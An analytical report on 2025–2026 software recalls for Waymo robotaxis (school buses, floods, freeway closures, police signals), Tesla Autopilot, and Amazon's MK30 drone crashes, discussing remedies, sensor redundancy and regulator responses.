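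The defect in the recall also seems to account for only part of the problem. Waymo linked 12 citations to it, all for events between 25 September and 14 November. Austin alone had counted 19 violations by 20 November, so at least seven of those had another cause or Waymo had not linked them to the defect. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) counts Atlanta's cases from May 2025. If any of them happened before 20 August, the new prediction method cannot have caused them. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs transport for the Austin district, told School Transportation News that Waymo's cars treated a school bus like a stop sign and that some did not stop at all. Waymo's explanation fits the cars that stopped and then moved off better than it fits those that never stopped.

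In early December, Hafezizadeh lent Waymo a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers, and the company tested two of its cars there for four hours. He said another two or three violations followed. A four-hour test can expose a gross failure to recognise a type of bus, but it provides little evidence about a fault that appears once in 1,000 encounters.

### The request to stop during school hours

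On 20 November the Austin district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 am and from 3:00 to 7:00 pm until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. According to a letter from the district's lawyer, quoted in NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), one of the district's videos showed a car passing a bus "while the student was still in the road". Four days later Tanya Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, followed up on the demand in an email to Waymo, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025). She asked whether the company had stopped operating at those times or planned to, whether it had a software fix, and whether it would file a recall for it.

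Waymo agreed to the recall but not to the halt. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company believed its recent fixes were sufficient. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) that the updates had raised performance around school buses "to a level better than human drivers".

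If Peña was right, a halt could have made children less safe, because some of Waymo's passengers would have travelled with human drivers instead. Human drivers also pass school buses. Austin had issued more than 7,000 citations for it, of which Waymo received 24, about a third of one per cent. That share doesn't show who drives better around buses, because the comparison depends on how many stopped buses each group met, and Waymo did not publish its figures.

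Travis Pickford, an assistant chief of the school district's police, compared Waymo with others who received a citation in the first semester, about 98 per cent of whom did not receive a second. The comparison is partly unfair to Waymo, since a fleet meets far more buses than one commuter and would collect more citations even at the same error rate. But it is reasonable to expect Waymo to improve after a citation, because its cars share their software and one correction can reach all of them, yet the violations continued. The fines gave the company little reason to hurry. EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* puts them at $300 each, so 24 citations would cost $7,200.

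The halt would have worked even without a correct diagnosis, unlike the software update or Zoox's 40 mph limit, because a car that is off the road while children board their buses cannot pass one. But it would have meant a large loss of service, just over eight hours every school day. A smaller restriction, such as keeping the cars away from bus routes at those times, might have given much of the same protection with less lost service.

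### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

The violation of 12 January 2026 did not happen in the way described in the recall. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends changes, is examining it along with the other Austin incidents under the number HWY26FH007. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account.

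At about 7:55 am, an empty Waymo car was driving east along East Oltorf Street, which has two lanes in each direction, a turning lane and no barrier between the two sides. An oncoming school bus had stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane next to it. The Waymo car sent its remote assistance centre the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle went by on the car's side of the road before an assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the vehicle behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in total, and none crashed.

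The NTSB has not yet determined the cause, or explained why the assistant gave the wrong answer and how clearly the assistant could see the bus. The sequence still shows a weakness in the arrangement, because the only answer that could change the car's behaviour was "No", the dangerous one. The car had already done the right thing, and it would have complied with the law by waiting until the arms folded back.

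As with Cruise's pullover, a wrong "No" from a remote assistant, which may send the car towards children, is far worse than a wrong "Yes", which makes it wait briefly. Waymo's cars meet thousands of school buses a week, according to Peña. If they asked for help with 200 active buses a week and assistants misjudged one in 100, the cars would make two illegal passes a week. A safer design would require more evidence for moving than for waiting. For example, it could require a second assistant to agree before the car moves, or keep the car stopped while its own cameras still detect an extended stop arm, whatever the remote answer.

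Remote assistance is meant only as advice, but in this case it decided the outcome. Waymo described its November remedy as resolving a conflict between two software rules. The remedy did not address the case of a car that stopped correctly and then received false information about what was in front of it.

### The same outcome by another route

A bus camera records the same offence whether the car's rules conflicted, a remote assistant in Michigan gave it a wrong answer, or the car failed to recognise that the bus's signals were on. Waymo seems to have taken the last possibility seriously, because it told reporters that it had worked with the Austin school district to collect data on "various light patterns and conditions".

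Suppose, using invented numbers, that Waymo's cars wrongly pass ten out of every 10,000 stopped buses: six because of the conflict between rules, three because the software does not recognise the lights, and one because of bad remote advice. An update that completely removes the conflict reduces the total to four. If a later release makes the software slightly worse at recognising lights, so that this problem causes nine wrong passes instead of three, the total returns to ten even though the repair still works.

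This affects how engineers should test a repair. The November update should pass a test that replays the October incidents and checks that making room for other vehicles no longer takes precedence. But a test that requires the car to stay stopped until the stop arm folds back, whatever might cause it to move, can catch all three causes and others that engineers have not thought of. They would have to repeat that test after every release, including those that seem unrelated to school buses, as the August release did.

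People can honestly disagree about whether a recall worked if they define the defect differently. Waymo defined its defect largely by cause, as something that appeared in August and ended with the hotfix. The Austin school district cared about the outcome. NHTSA also used a broad definition. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter sent to Waymo on 3 December, the agency asked about any case in which a car passed a school bus that was preparing to load or unload, doing so, or finishing, or that had its stop arm out. Waymo could have repaired the defect in its filing and still have had many incidents under that definition.

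### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles and replaces the earlier evaluation. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), an article on Bot Mutiny, a website that reports on AI failures, quotes the opening document. NHTSA had identified "a large number of reported incidents", most of which happened after Waymo finished installing the remedy on 17 November 2025. The agency will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

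NHTSA has kept the total confidential. Most publicly known incidents happened before the remedy was complete. Austin and Atlanta had together counted 33 by late January 2026, about 25 of which had happened by 20 November 2025. The majority NHTSA reported must therefore consist largely of other incidents, perhaps from Waymo's own records or from later in 2026, unless the agency left out many of the early ones.

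The remedy may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo had corrected every car, and roughly 35 weeks of school followed before the query opened. At a constant rate, about 80 per cent of incidents would have come after the remedy. If the remedy had cut the rate by 70 per cent, slightly more than half still would have. Growth in the number of trips would raise both figures. NHTSA's finding shows that Waymo's cars continued to pass stopped buses, but without the number of times they encountered one, it doesn't show how much the remedy helped.

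NHTSA may close the query without further action or press Waymo for a new or wider recall. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

That reply deserves some weight. Schools were open for about 20 weeks between the end of March and the query. At Austin's rate around the turn of the year, Waymo would have received about 20 citations in that city alone, so receiving none would not be luck. If the cameras and the police worked as before, something had improved. But violations can go uncited, particularly in cities where few buses have cameras. And an improvement that began in the spring of 2026 is little evidence for a remedy that Waymo finished installing the previous November. Quite possibly, the November remedy was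 inadequate and later changes to the software or remote assistance solved most of the problem.

In a December 2025 letter, NHTSA asked Waymo for most of the data needed to settle the matter. It requested the number of times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. For each incident, it also requested the exact software version, the time of any request for remote help, how Waymo had learned of the incident, and its cause. Waymo had to reply by 20 January 2026 or it could face civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

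With up-to-date figures of this kind, anyone could calculate how often the cars passed stopped buses under each release and for what reason. If the conflict between rules disappeared after November while other causes continued, the remedy worked but was too narrow, and if the conflict came back, the remedy failed. A fair test of Peña's claim about human drivers would also need the rate at which they pass stopped buses on the same streets at the same times of day.

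The public figures allow only a crude estimate. If "thousands" of encounters a week means at least 2,000, the 12 citations in the seven weeks up to 14 November amount to fewer than one per 1,000 encounters. The true violation rate was higher by an unknown amount, because this figure excludes passes that no camera recorded or that Waymo attributed to another cause.

If Waymo made significant safety improvements after November, some of them may have corrected the same dangerous behaviour as the recall did. Yet an operator can release such changes as ordinary updates, without a recall. According to EcoloAuto, Waymo favours further discussion of how recall procedures should apply to vehicle software that changes over time.

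### Tesla's Autopilot recall, where customers own the cars

Waymo owns every vehicle in its recall, so it could update them all within 12 days, look up which software each had been running, and park the whole fleet if it chose. Tesla has much less control over the cars it has sold.

The Autopilot recall of December 2023 covered about two million cars in the United States. The update gave drivers more prominent warnings and added further checks on their attention. In April 2024, NHTSA opened a query into the remedy. It noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could readily reverse it. A car could therefore count as repaired even if its owner had turned off part of the repair. The query was still open more than a year after it began, well past NHTSA's eight-month target.

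Waymo needed its software to keep a car still, whereas Tesla also needed its software to change what drivers did, and some drivers actively resist being monitored. Engineers can replay a recorded encounter with a school bus to see whether new software would have waited, but they cannot use a recording to learn how a bored driver will respond to an extra warning. Autopilot is also harder to withdraw. The Austin district could ask one company to keep its cars off the road during school hours, while Tesla would have had to disable a feature in cars that belonged to other people, or rely on two million owners not to use it.

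The query into Waymo's remedy could end in a similar way to another Tesla investigation. In April 2026 NHTSA closed its inquiry into "actually smart summon", which lets owners move a parked car short distances by phone. The inquiry covered about 2.59 million vehicles, some of which had hit parked cars, garage doors and gates. Tesla had sent out several updates, including some that improved detection of obstacles and blocked cameras. NHTSA decided that the incidents were too rare and too minor to justify further action after those fixes, according to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*. It added that closing the inquiry was not a finding that no safety defect existed.

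## Waymo on freeways in 2026

Waymo's cars stayed in service throughout the school-bus repair. In 2026 some of them drove into floodwater and others into closed freeway lanes, and this time Waymo narrowed their scope of operation, its term for the operational design domain. The cars still carried passengers, but not on certain roads or in certain weather. Such limits can take effect within hours, long before new software is ready. Keeping the cars off every freeway worked, but Waymo failed to keep them away from individual closed lanes, and in November 2026 California barred them from its freeways.

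### Floodwater and an interim remedy

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, but it only slowed down and kept going. Waymo described the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), saying that on faster roads a car may slow for a flooded lane without stopping. It did not explain why the software responded this way after detecting the water. Slowing is right for a shallow puddle, and stopping suddenly on a fast road risks a collision from behind, so the behaviour may have been a compromise between that risk and the danger of deep water.

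Waymo used weather controls and map changes that same day to keep all 3,791 affected vehicles off fast roads at times and places where flooding was more likely. It could act so quickly because this interim remedy did not require new driving software. A car that encountered deep water on a fast road might still have driven into it, but the restrictions made such encounters less likely.

How much the April restrictions reduce the chance of a car entering floodwater depends on how well Waymo can predict floods, and a blocked drain can flood an underpass even in ordinary rain. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The restrictions, which were an interim remedy, had not prevented this, possibly because they did not cover slower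 streets or because they missed the floods.

NHTSA told Waymo in a letter dated 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), that the company had not yet described a remedy and would have to file an amended report. The letter set no deadline for finishing the work. It is unclear whether a final remedy has followed.

### Thirteen entries in April and May

Waymo began offering freeway rides in late 2025. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, has called freeway driving very easy to learn and very hard to master, according to Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?*. On a city street, a car that misreads a scene can often recover by braking. But braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car needs nearly seven times the distance to brake at 65 mph as at 25 mph.

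The first incidents listed in Waymo's recall filing happened in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. The cars drove past ramp closure signs and into construction zones that the road authorities had scheduled. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved the cars' awareness of closures and their response to them. The chronology doesn't give the restriction's end date or the area it covered, but Waymo's cars were driving on Bay Area freeways by 18 May.

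That day seven of them drove between the cones into lanes under construction. Waymo said the software may have given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. A car might, for example, have moved into a coned-off lane to avoid a vehicle the software classed as dangerous. One passenger, Elliot Slade, whose car may have been among the seven, told CBS News that in May it sped up in a construction zone despite the signs and flashing lights, with police in pursuit.

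The measures that followed the Phoenix entries may have been too narrow to prevent this. Better information about planned closures helps a car that would otherwise miss a sign, but it does much less to stop a car from entering a closed lane that it treats as the safest place to go.

On 19 May the committee restricted freeway driving again, this time until Waymo had found and dealt with the root causes. Waymo's Safety Board asked for more information on 1 June and decided on a recall a week later. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. New software began to reach them on 16 June, freeway driving resumed on 25 June, and every car capable of driverless operation had the update by 29 June. (Press reports put the return a month later. Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, described it as just beginning on 29 July. Both dates can be right if the cars drove without paying passengers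 at first.)

The amended filing of 2 July lists what changed:

| Change | Made through | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Better recognition of freeway construction zones | Software | Keep the car out |
| Construction zones rank higher against other hazards | Software | Keep the car out |
| Better identification of planned construction zones | Operations | Keep the car out |
| Lower speed when the car may be in a construction zone | Software | Limit the harm after a wrong entry |
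| Better response to emergency vehicles in such a zone | Software | Limit the harm after a wrong entry |
| More scope for remote assistance inside a zone | Operations | Limit the harm after a wrong entry |

The last three changes are sensible because they provide for cases where the first three fail. They also depend on one another, since remote help is of little use until the car has slowed down, and the car slows down only if it detects that it may be in a construction zone. A car at 70 mph covers about 100 feet a second, so if a remote assistant takes ten seconds to look at the scene and reply, the car has travelled about 1,000 feet through the work zone. Andrew Hawkins, transport editor of The Verge, made the same point about delay in KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026).

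Outsiders had little chance to assess the repair before the cars returned to freeways. The version of the form that NHTSA received on 17 June described the remedy in one sentence, and the version with the details above came a week after freeway driving resumed. Neither version includes test results.

### Eleven more in October and November

Eight Waymo cars drove into closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, as Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles marked the closures, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*.

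On the last of those days, California Highway Patrol officers were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, in what is known as a traffic break, so that debris could be removed from the road. A driverless Waymo car sped past the stopped vehicles and tried to get round the patrol cars. Several officers had to block it with their cruisers before it stayed back, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), and a video of the chase drew more than 3.3 million views. The incident may be one of the eight, since Waymo's count included lanes closed by patrol cars.

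Also on 6 November, Waymo narrowed the cars' scope of operation to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", in the words of the recall filing quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three more cars entered lanes coned off for construction. Waymo added restrictions on 10 and 11 November, and by the 11th all 4,488 vehicles in the new recall, 26E086, had an interim remedy that took them off freeways completely.

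The California DMV's date doesn't match the one in the recall filing. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the DMV told the Associated Press that three Waymo cars entered a construction zone on US Route 101 on 5 November. If that was a separate event, groups of three cars made the same mistake twice in five days. If it was the same event, one of the dates is wrong, and the DMV's date would put the entry before Waymo narrowed the scope. Waymo had little reason to date a failure after its own restriction if it happened earlier, so the filing's date is probably right for the event it describes.

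Waymo's restrictions in 2026 differed in how much the company had to know for them to work:

| Date | Restriction | What Waymo had to know | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April | Fast roads off limits when flooding is likely | Where and when roads would flood | Pauses in Georgia and Texas in May after cars entered flooded streets |
| After the Phoenix entries | Freeway limits until cars handled closures better | Which ramps and lanes were closed | Seven entries on 18 May |
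| 19 May | Freeway limits until Waymo had dealt with the causes | Whether a road was a freeway | No further entries in the June recall |
| 6 November | Less exposure to closed lanes | Which lanes were closed | Three entries on 9 November |
| 11 November | No driverless freeway trips | Whether a road was a freeway | Still in force on 30 November |

A freeway ban is easier to apply than a restriction based on closed lanes, because maps show which roads are freeways and that rarely changes. Lanes can close within minutes, crews may put their cones somewhere other than where the plan shows them, and police traffic breaks have no published schedule. The lane restriction would therefore require Waymo to know in advance about the conditions its cars were failing to recognise on the road. Zoox's 40 mph limit after the Las Vegas crash was similarly easy to apply, because a car can always measure its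 own speed.

Suspending all freeway rides loses Waymo more business than a narrower restriction would. Waymo offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas, according to WPXI's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in automated vehicle safety, said that the company needs freeways to reach airports, which he called a "huge fraction of the value they can unlock". Without freeway rides, some passengers will take longer Waymo trips on surface streets, and others will take the freeway with a human driver. An operator therefore has a strong incentive to try the narrower restriction first, as Waymo did on 6 November, but this was a poor choice because a remedy had already failed once.

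### One fault or several

Waymo's filings point to more than one fault. In Phoenix the cars missed signs at the ramp. In the Bay Area they drove between cones, and Waymo did not establish whether the software had ranked other hazards above the closure, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The November recall, as quoted by Wilkins, concerns "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. That description could cover both earlier faults and new ones, such as failing to understand a line of patrol cars.

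The June recall covered only the fifth generation of Waymo's ADS, because no other version could then use freeways without a human driver. The November recall also covers the sixth. Wilkins reports that the autumn entries involved both generations, so the June repair probably did not fully work on the cars that received it.

On 9 November, three cars drove into lanes that construction crews had closed with cones, almost exactly as seven cars had in May. This is the best evidence that part of the original problem remained. The June software was supposed to make the cars better at recognising construction zones and less likely to enter them. The May entries had two suspected causes, incorrect ranking of hazards and weak recognition of the zones, and the software may have fixed only the first. Waymo hasn't published enough to confirm this.

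The raw counts can't show whether Waymo made progress. They fell only slightly, from 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May to 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. But Waymo expanded its California service in August, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026), so its cars may have passed many more closures in the autumn. The entries are also not independent. Five happened on one day in April, seven on one day in May and three on one day in November. Cars with the same software that meet the same cones are likely to make the same mistake, so the seven entries in May may be closer to one repeated failure. If they all happened at one site, alerting the rest of the fleet after the first could have prevented most of the others.

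Koopman has suggested a deeper reason for the recurrence. According to Clubic, he says Waymo has moved towards "end-to-end" AI, which learns to drive from examples and has fewer rules written by engineers, and that a subtle detail such as the gap between two cones can confuse such a system. If he is right, Waymo has to train the software on more examples of closures and then test whether it can recognise closures that look different from those examples. The filings neither confirm nor contradict his explanation, because the phrase "more appropriately prioritize", in Waymo's account of the June update, could describe either a rewritten rule or a retrained model.

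### California's order

The DMV acted under rules it adopted on 28 April 2026, which gave the state two new tools. One is the notice of noncompliance, which lets police cite the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, since there is no driver to ticket. A notice also creates a record of the violation that doesn't come from the company's own monitoring, much as the bus cameras did in Austin.

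The other tool is the partial restriction. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that the DMV added a freeway ban to Waymo's deployment permit on 11 November. Freedom Bunker reports that the order also applies to its driverless testing permit. Waymo may not run driverless cars on any freeway in the state. The DMV could not order a partial restriction against Cruise in 2023. Without that option, it might have waited longer to act against Waymo, because a suspension would have ended a large and mostly uneventful city service over a problem on freeways.

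The department called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars repeatedly entered zones where people and equipment were working. It stressed that the November incidents came after an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action for similar incidents in May. Koopman called the order "more of a firm hand than we've seen before".

The order has no end date. Waymo must show that it has taken "effective corrective actions", and the DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards. These requirements are broader than the closed-lane recall, so Waymo could finish the recall remedy and still fail to satisfy the state. The DMV's public statement doesn't specify a number of test miles or an acceptable error rate. Waymo will have to propose its own evidence, and the DMV will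 have to decide whether it is enough.

A partial restriction also depends on a judgement about where the fault is dangerous. Waymo's cars still drive on city streets, which have cones, road workers and police officers too. The lower speeds there don't make the cars better at recognising a closure, but they make a mistake easier to correct and less likely to kill, which is a fair reason to treat city streets and freeways differently.

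Waymo halted freeway rides in its other markets on the same day as the order, according to its spokesperson, but the public learned of both only on 17 November. It has continued to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. The California DMV has no authority in other states, so Waymo could resume driverless freeway trips in Phoenix, Miami or Austin without its approval. Rivers reported on 30 November that the cars were still off freeways and Waymo was still working on the remedy, so the company entered December 2026 without a date for returning.

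A week earlier, Hawkins had told KJZZ that Waymo had sent its whole fleet a software update for "these exact issues". He may have been thinking of a different recall.

### An officer hidden from view

Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, each covering 4,488 vehicles. It had already finished the repair for the second, 26E087. On 8 May a Waymo car approached an intersection where police officers were directing traffic by hand, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026). The car stopped when an officer signalled it to, but crossing traffic then hid the officer from its sensors. When the intersection looked clear, the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction.

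The car's software had correctly interpreted the officer's signal but did not keep the instruction in force once the officer was out of sight. A human driver would normally remember being told to wait and assume that the officer was still there behind the traffic.

A crash report that Waymo sent to NHTSA probably describes the same collision, though the copy in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) has the day removed. The collision happened in Austin in May, at an intersection where police were directing traffic. The Waymo car was moving at 8 mph, both vehicles needed a tow, and Waymo reported no injuries. According to the report, the Waymo car stopped and then went ahead "after cross traffic cleared", and an officer had directed the other car into the intersection. Waymo did not mention that an officer had told its own car to stop. If this is the crash in the recall, a reader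 of the first report would have had no reason to suspect a fault in how the car remembers signals.

Waymo sent out the new software in stages from mid-September and finished on 6 November, as The Straits Times confirms. That was almost six months after the crash, compared with the five weeks between the Bay Area entries and the return to freeways in June. The slower repair may be the better one, because the problem was more precisely defined. Engineers could trace a single collision to one missing behaviour, describe what the car should have done, and test the new software by hiding a simulated officer behind simulated traffic. For closed lanes, they had two suspected causes and had to account for a wide variety of cones, signs and vehicles.

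For this repair, Waymo has to decide how long an officer's signal should apply and what should cancel it. A car that drops the signal too soon repeats the May crash, while one that never drops it may block the intersection after the officer has left. Either error could appear in places where nobody has tested the rule. Tiền Phong reports that the May crash is the only collision Waymo has linked to the defect. With only one known case, a few months without another collision after November would not be strong evidence that the repair works.

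### Waymo's crash record

Waymo usually defends its safety by saying that its cars crash much less than human drivers. Its cars had driven more than 200 million miles autonomously by August 2026, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Potter quotes the company's claims of 95 per cent fewer serious crashes and 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers. These figures depend on how Waymo chose the human drivers for comparison, but the claimed difference is large enough that a modest flaw in the comparison would not erase it.

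The figures are rates, which are the right way to compare a growing fleet with other drivers. In Los Angeles, crashes involving Waymo's cars tripled in a year, but the Los Angeles Times found from federal data that the company's crash rate per million miles was falling. For example, a fleet that drives four times as far with a crash rate a quarter lower has three times as many crashes.

A single crash rate for all roads can still hide a problem on one type of road. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human drivers covering Waymo's mileage would have had 100 injury crashes, 97 on streets and three on freeways. If Waymo's cars had 12 on streets and six on freeways, they would have had 82 per cent fewer crashes overall but twice as many on freeways. Waymo had offered freeway rides for less than a year when it passed 200 million miles, so its overall figure probably reflects mostly city driving.

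The closed-lane entries show how often the cars create a dangerous situation, whether or not anyone gets hurt. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the 11 autumn entries, so they add nothing to its crash statistics. But so few entries without injury are weak evidence of safety. Even if one entry in 500 killed a road worker, there would be about a 95 per cent chance of no deaths in the 24 entries covered by the two freeway recalls. The workers and police officers who face this risk are on foot, in lanes they have been told are closed to traffic.

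None of this disproves Waymo's claim about its overall record. Human drivers enter closed lanes too, and nobody can say whether Waymo's cars are worse at avoiding them without knowing how often humans do it. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, told a local television station that automated vehicles remain safer than human drivers but often "can't understand context". The crash record is a good argument for leaving Waymo's cars on city streets while the company works on the repair, but it is little help in deciding when they should return to freeways. The DMV would need to know how many closed lanes the cars meet and how many they enter, with both the old and the new software, to decide that.

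## Amazon's delivery drones and the false landing signal

On 16 December 2024, two Amazon delivery drones cut power to their motors more than 180 feet above a test range in Pendleton, Oregon, because their software wrongly registered a landing. A shutdown in flight makes a drone fall, whereas a robotaxi that shuts itself down may block a road. Zoox and Waymo decided for themselves when their repaired software was ready for the road, but Amazon needed approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States.

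### Two falls in four minutes

Both drones were MK30s, the current model in Amazon's Prime Air service. An MK30 takes off vertically on six propellers, then flies on its wings at about 67 mph to customers up to 7.5 miles away. It drops a package of up to five pounds from about 13 feet and returns to its base without a pilot steering it.

*Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (Claims Journal, 2025), a republished Bloomberg report based on NTSB documents, gives the fullest account of the crashes. The first drone had dropped its package at a mock house and flown back to its landing pad. It was 217 feet up and starting to land when it cut power to all six propellers. Four minutes later, a second drone did the same at 183 feet. Nobody was hurt in either crash. Ignoring air resistance, a fall from 217 feet takes less than four seconds and ends at about 80 mph.

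The MK30 used lidar to measure its height above the ground. After a software update, the lidar gave false readings indicating that the drone was on the ground, so the software switched off the motors, as it should after a real landing. The NTSB's probable cause finding, as copied in its *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, cites "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update". The fault was therefore a regression, like the one behind Waymo's school-bus violations.

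According to DroneDJ (2025), the update had made the lidar more sensitive. That would explain how rain could confuse it. A raindrop close to the sensor reflects a little light back almost at once, which looks like a surface a few inches away. Software normally has to discard these faint early reflections, and a more sensitive setting would accept more of them.

Sources disagree about whether it was raining. Claims Journal describes light rain, and Engadget's *Amazon puts its drone deliveries on hold following two crash incidents* says Amazon reportedly linked the fault to drizzle. But *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, in the aviation magazine FLYING, says the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day. The standard precipitation entry in NTSB reports usually comes from a nearby weather station, which can miss a light local shower. Rain is still the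 more likely explanation because, according to NTSB documents that Bloomberg reviewed, the update made it easier for rain to confuse the sensors.

The disagreement affects the choice of repair. Engineers could try to filter out raindrops if rain caused the false readings, but that filter might fail if something else did. A second way of confirming a landing would help in either case.

Amazon was testing the new software at a closed range when the drones fell. The test was partly successful because it exposed the regression away from customers.

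### The landing switches on the earlier model

The MK30's predecessor, the MK27, also had a lidar, plus two squat switches, metal prongs under the drone that the ground pushed in at touchdown. One of three people who spoke to Bloomberg anonymously said the MK27 registered a landing only if two of its three sensors detected one. Amazon's engineers left the switches off the MK30.

By that account, the MK27's rule would have prevented the false landing signal from shutting off the motors in Oregon. Nothing presses on a prong 217 feet up, so both switches would have indicated flight and outvoted the lidar two to one. Neither a change to the lidar's software nor drizzle could have affected the switches.

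Amazon called Bloomberg's report misleading. Amazon spokesperson Kate Kudrna said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident, and that the company had found ways to replicate the removed sensors. She has a point about the drone as a whole, since a prong can jam or break and the MK30 may be safer in other respects. But she didn't explain how this shutdown could have happened with two working switches.

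Amazon has not explained why it removed them. One of Bloomberg's sources suggested that a change in the delivery method was part of the reason. Amazon designed the MK27 to be able to land in customers' yards, while the MK30 normally lands only at its base. Amazon may also have removed them to save weight and cost.

### What a second sensor is worth

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lidar falsely detects the ground on one landing approach in 10,000, and that each squat switch sticks in the pressed position just as often. A drone that relies on the lidar alone will then shut down in the air on one approach in 10,000.

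Under the two-of-three rule, two sensors must be wrong on the same approach. If they fail independently, any particular pair is wrong together once in 100 million approaches. Three sensors make three possible pairs, so the total is about three in 100 million. Amazon's target of 500 million drone deliveries a year by the end of the decade gives a sense of scale:

| Landing sensors | False landings per 500 million approaches |
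|---|---|
| One lidar | 50,000 |
| Three sensors that fail independently, two of which must agree | 15 |
| Three lidars, when a tenth of false readings have a cause that affects all three | About 5,000 |
| Three lidars, when all false readings have a cause that affects all three | 50,000 |

The usual calculation goes wrong in the third row. If a tenth of a lidar's false readings come from a shared cause, such as rain or a bad update, then on one approach in 100,000 all three lidars give the same wrong answer and that answer passes the vote. This is more than 300 times the rate for independent sensors. In the last row, the two extra lidars provide no benefit.

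The Oregon crashes looked like they had a shared cause. If each drone had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of a false landing signal, a second failure four minutes after the first would be very unlikely. The two drones flew in the same conditions, and the NTSB blamed a software update.

Squat switches are not perfectly independent either, because ice or mud could hold both of them in. Two jammed switches would outvote a working lidar. A stricter rule would require the lidar and at least one switch to agree, so that neither type of sensor could shut down the motors alone.

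Amazon says its engineers remove single points of failure, such as a power source shared by a component and its backup. They also disable the main flight computer during tests to check that a backup takes over. But a backup computer that receives the same lidar reading and applies the same landing rule will switch off the motors too.

### Checking whether a landing is possible

A plausibility check compares a sensor reading with what is physically possible, and can often use equipment the machine already has. A drone that descends at ten feet a second needs about 22 seconds to reach the ground from 217 feet. If its lidar reading drops from 217 feet to zero in a tenth of a second, the drone would have to be falling at almost 1,500 mph. Software can reject that reading without identifying the cause, which could be rain, dust or a programming error.

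This check misses a false reading that drifts down at ten feet a second, because such a reading looks like a normal descent. Comparing the lidar with a different kind of measurement covers that case. Air pressure is about 0.8 per cent lower at 217 feet than on the ground, a difference that an ordinary barometric sensor can easily detect. Satellite positioning also estimates height, and neither method depends on reflected light.

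The software can also test its conclusion that the drone has landed before acting on it. It could reduce the motors' power slightly and check for movement. If the drone starts to sink, it is still in the air, and the software can restore power after a drop of only a few feet.

Amazon has not published the landing rule that the MK30 used in December 2024. The rule may have included some checks of this kind, but if so, they did not prevent the shutdown. As with Cruise's pullover manoeuvre, the action that would do more harm if taken by mistake should require stronger evidence. A drone that cuts its power in flight falls, while one that is slow to recognise a landing usually just spins its propellers for a few more seconds.

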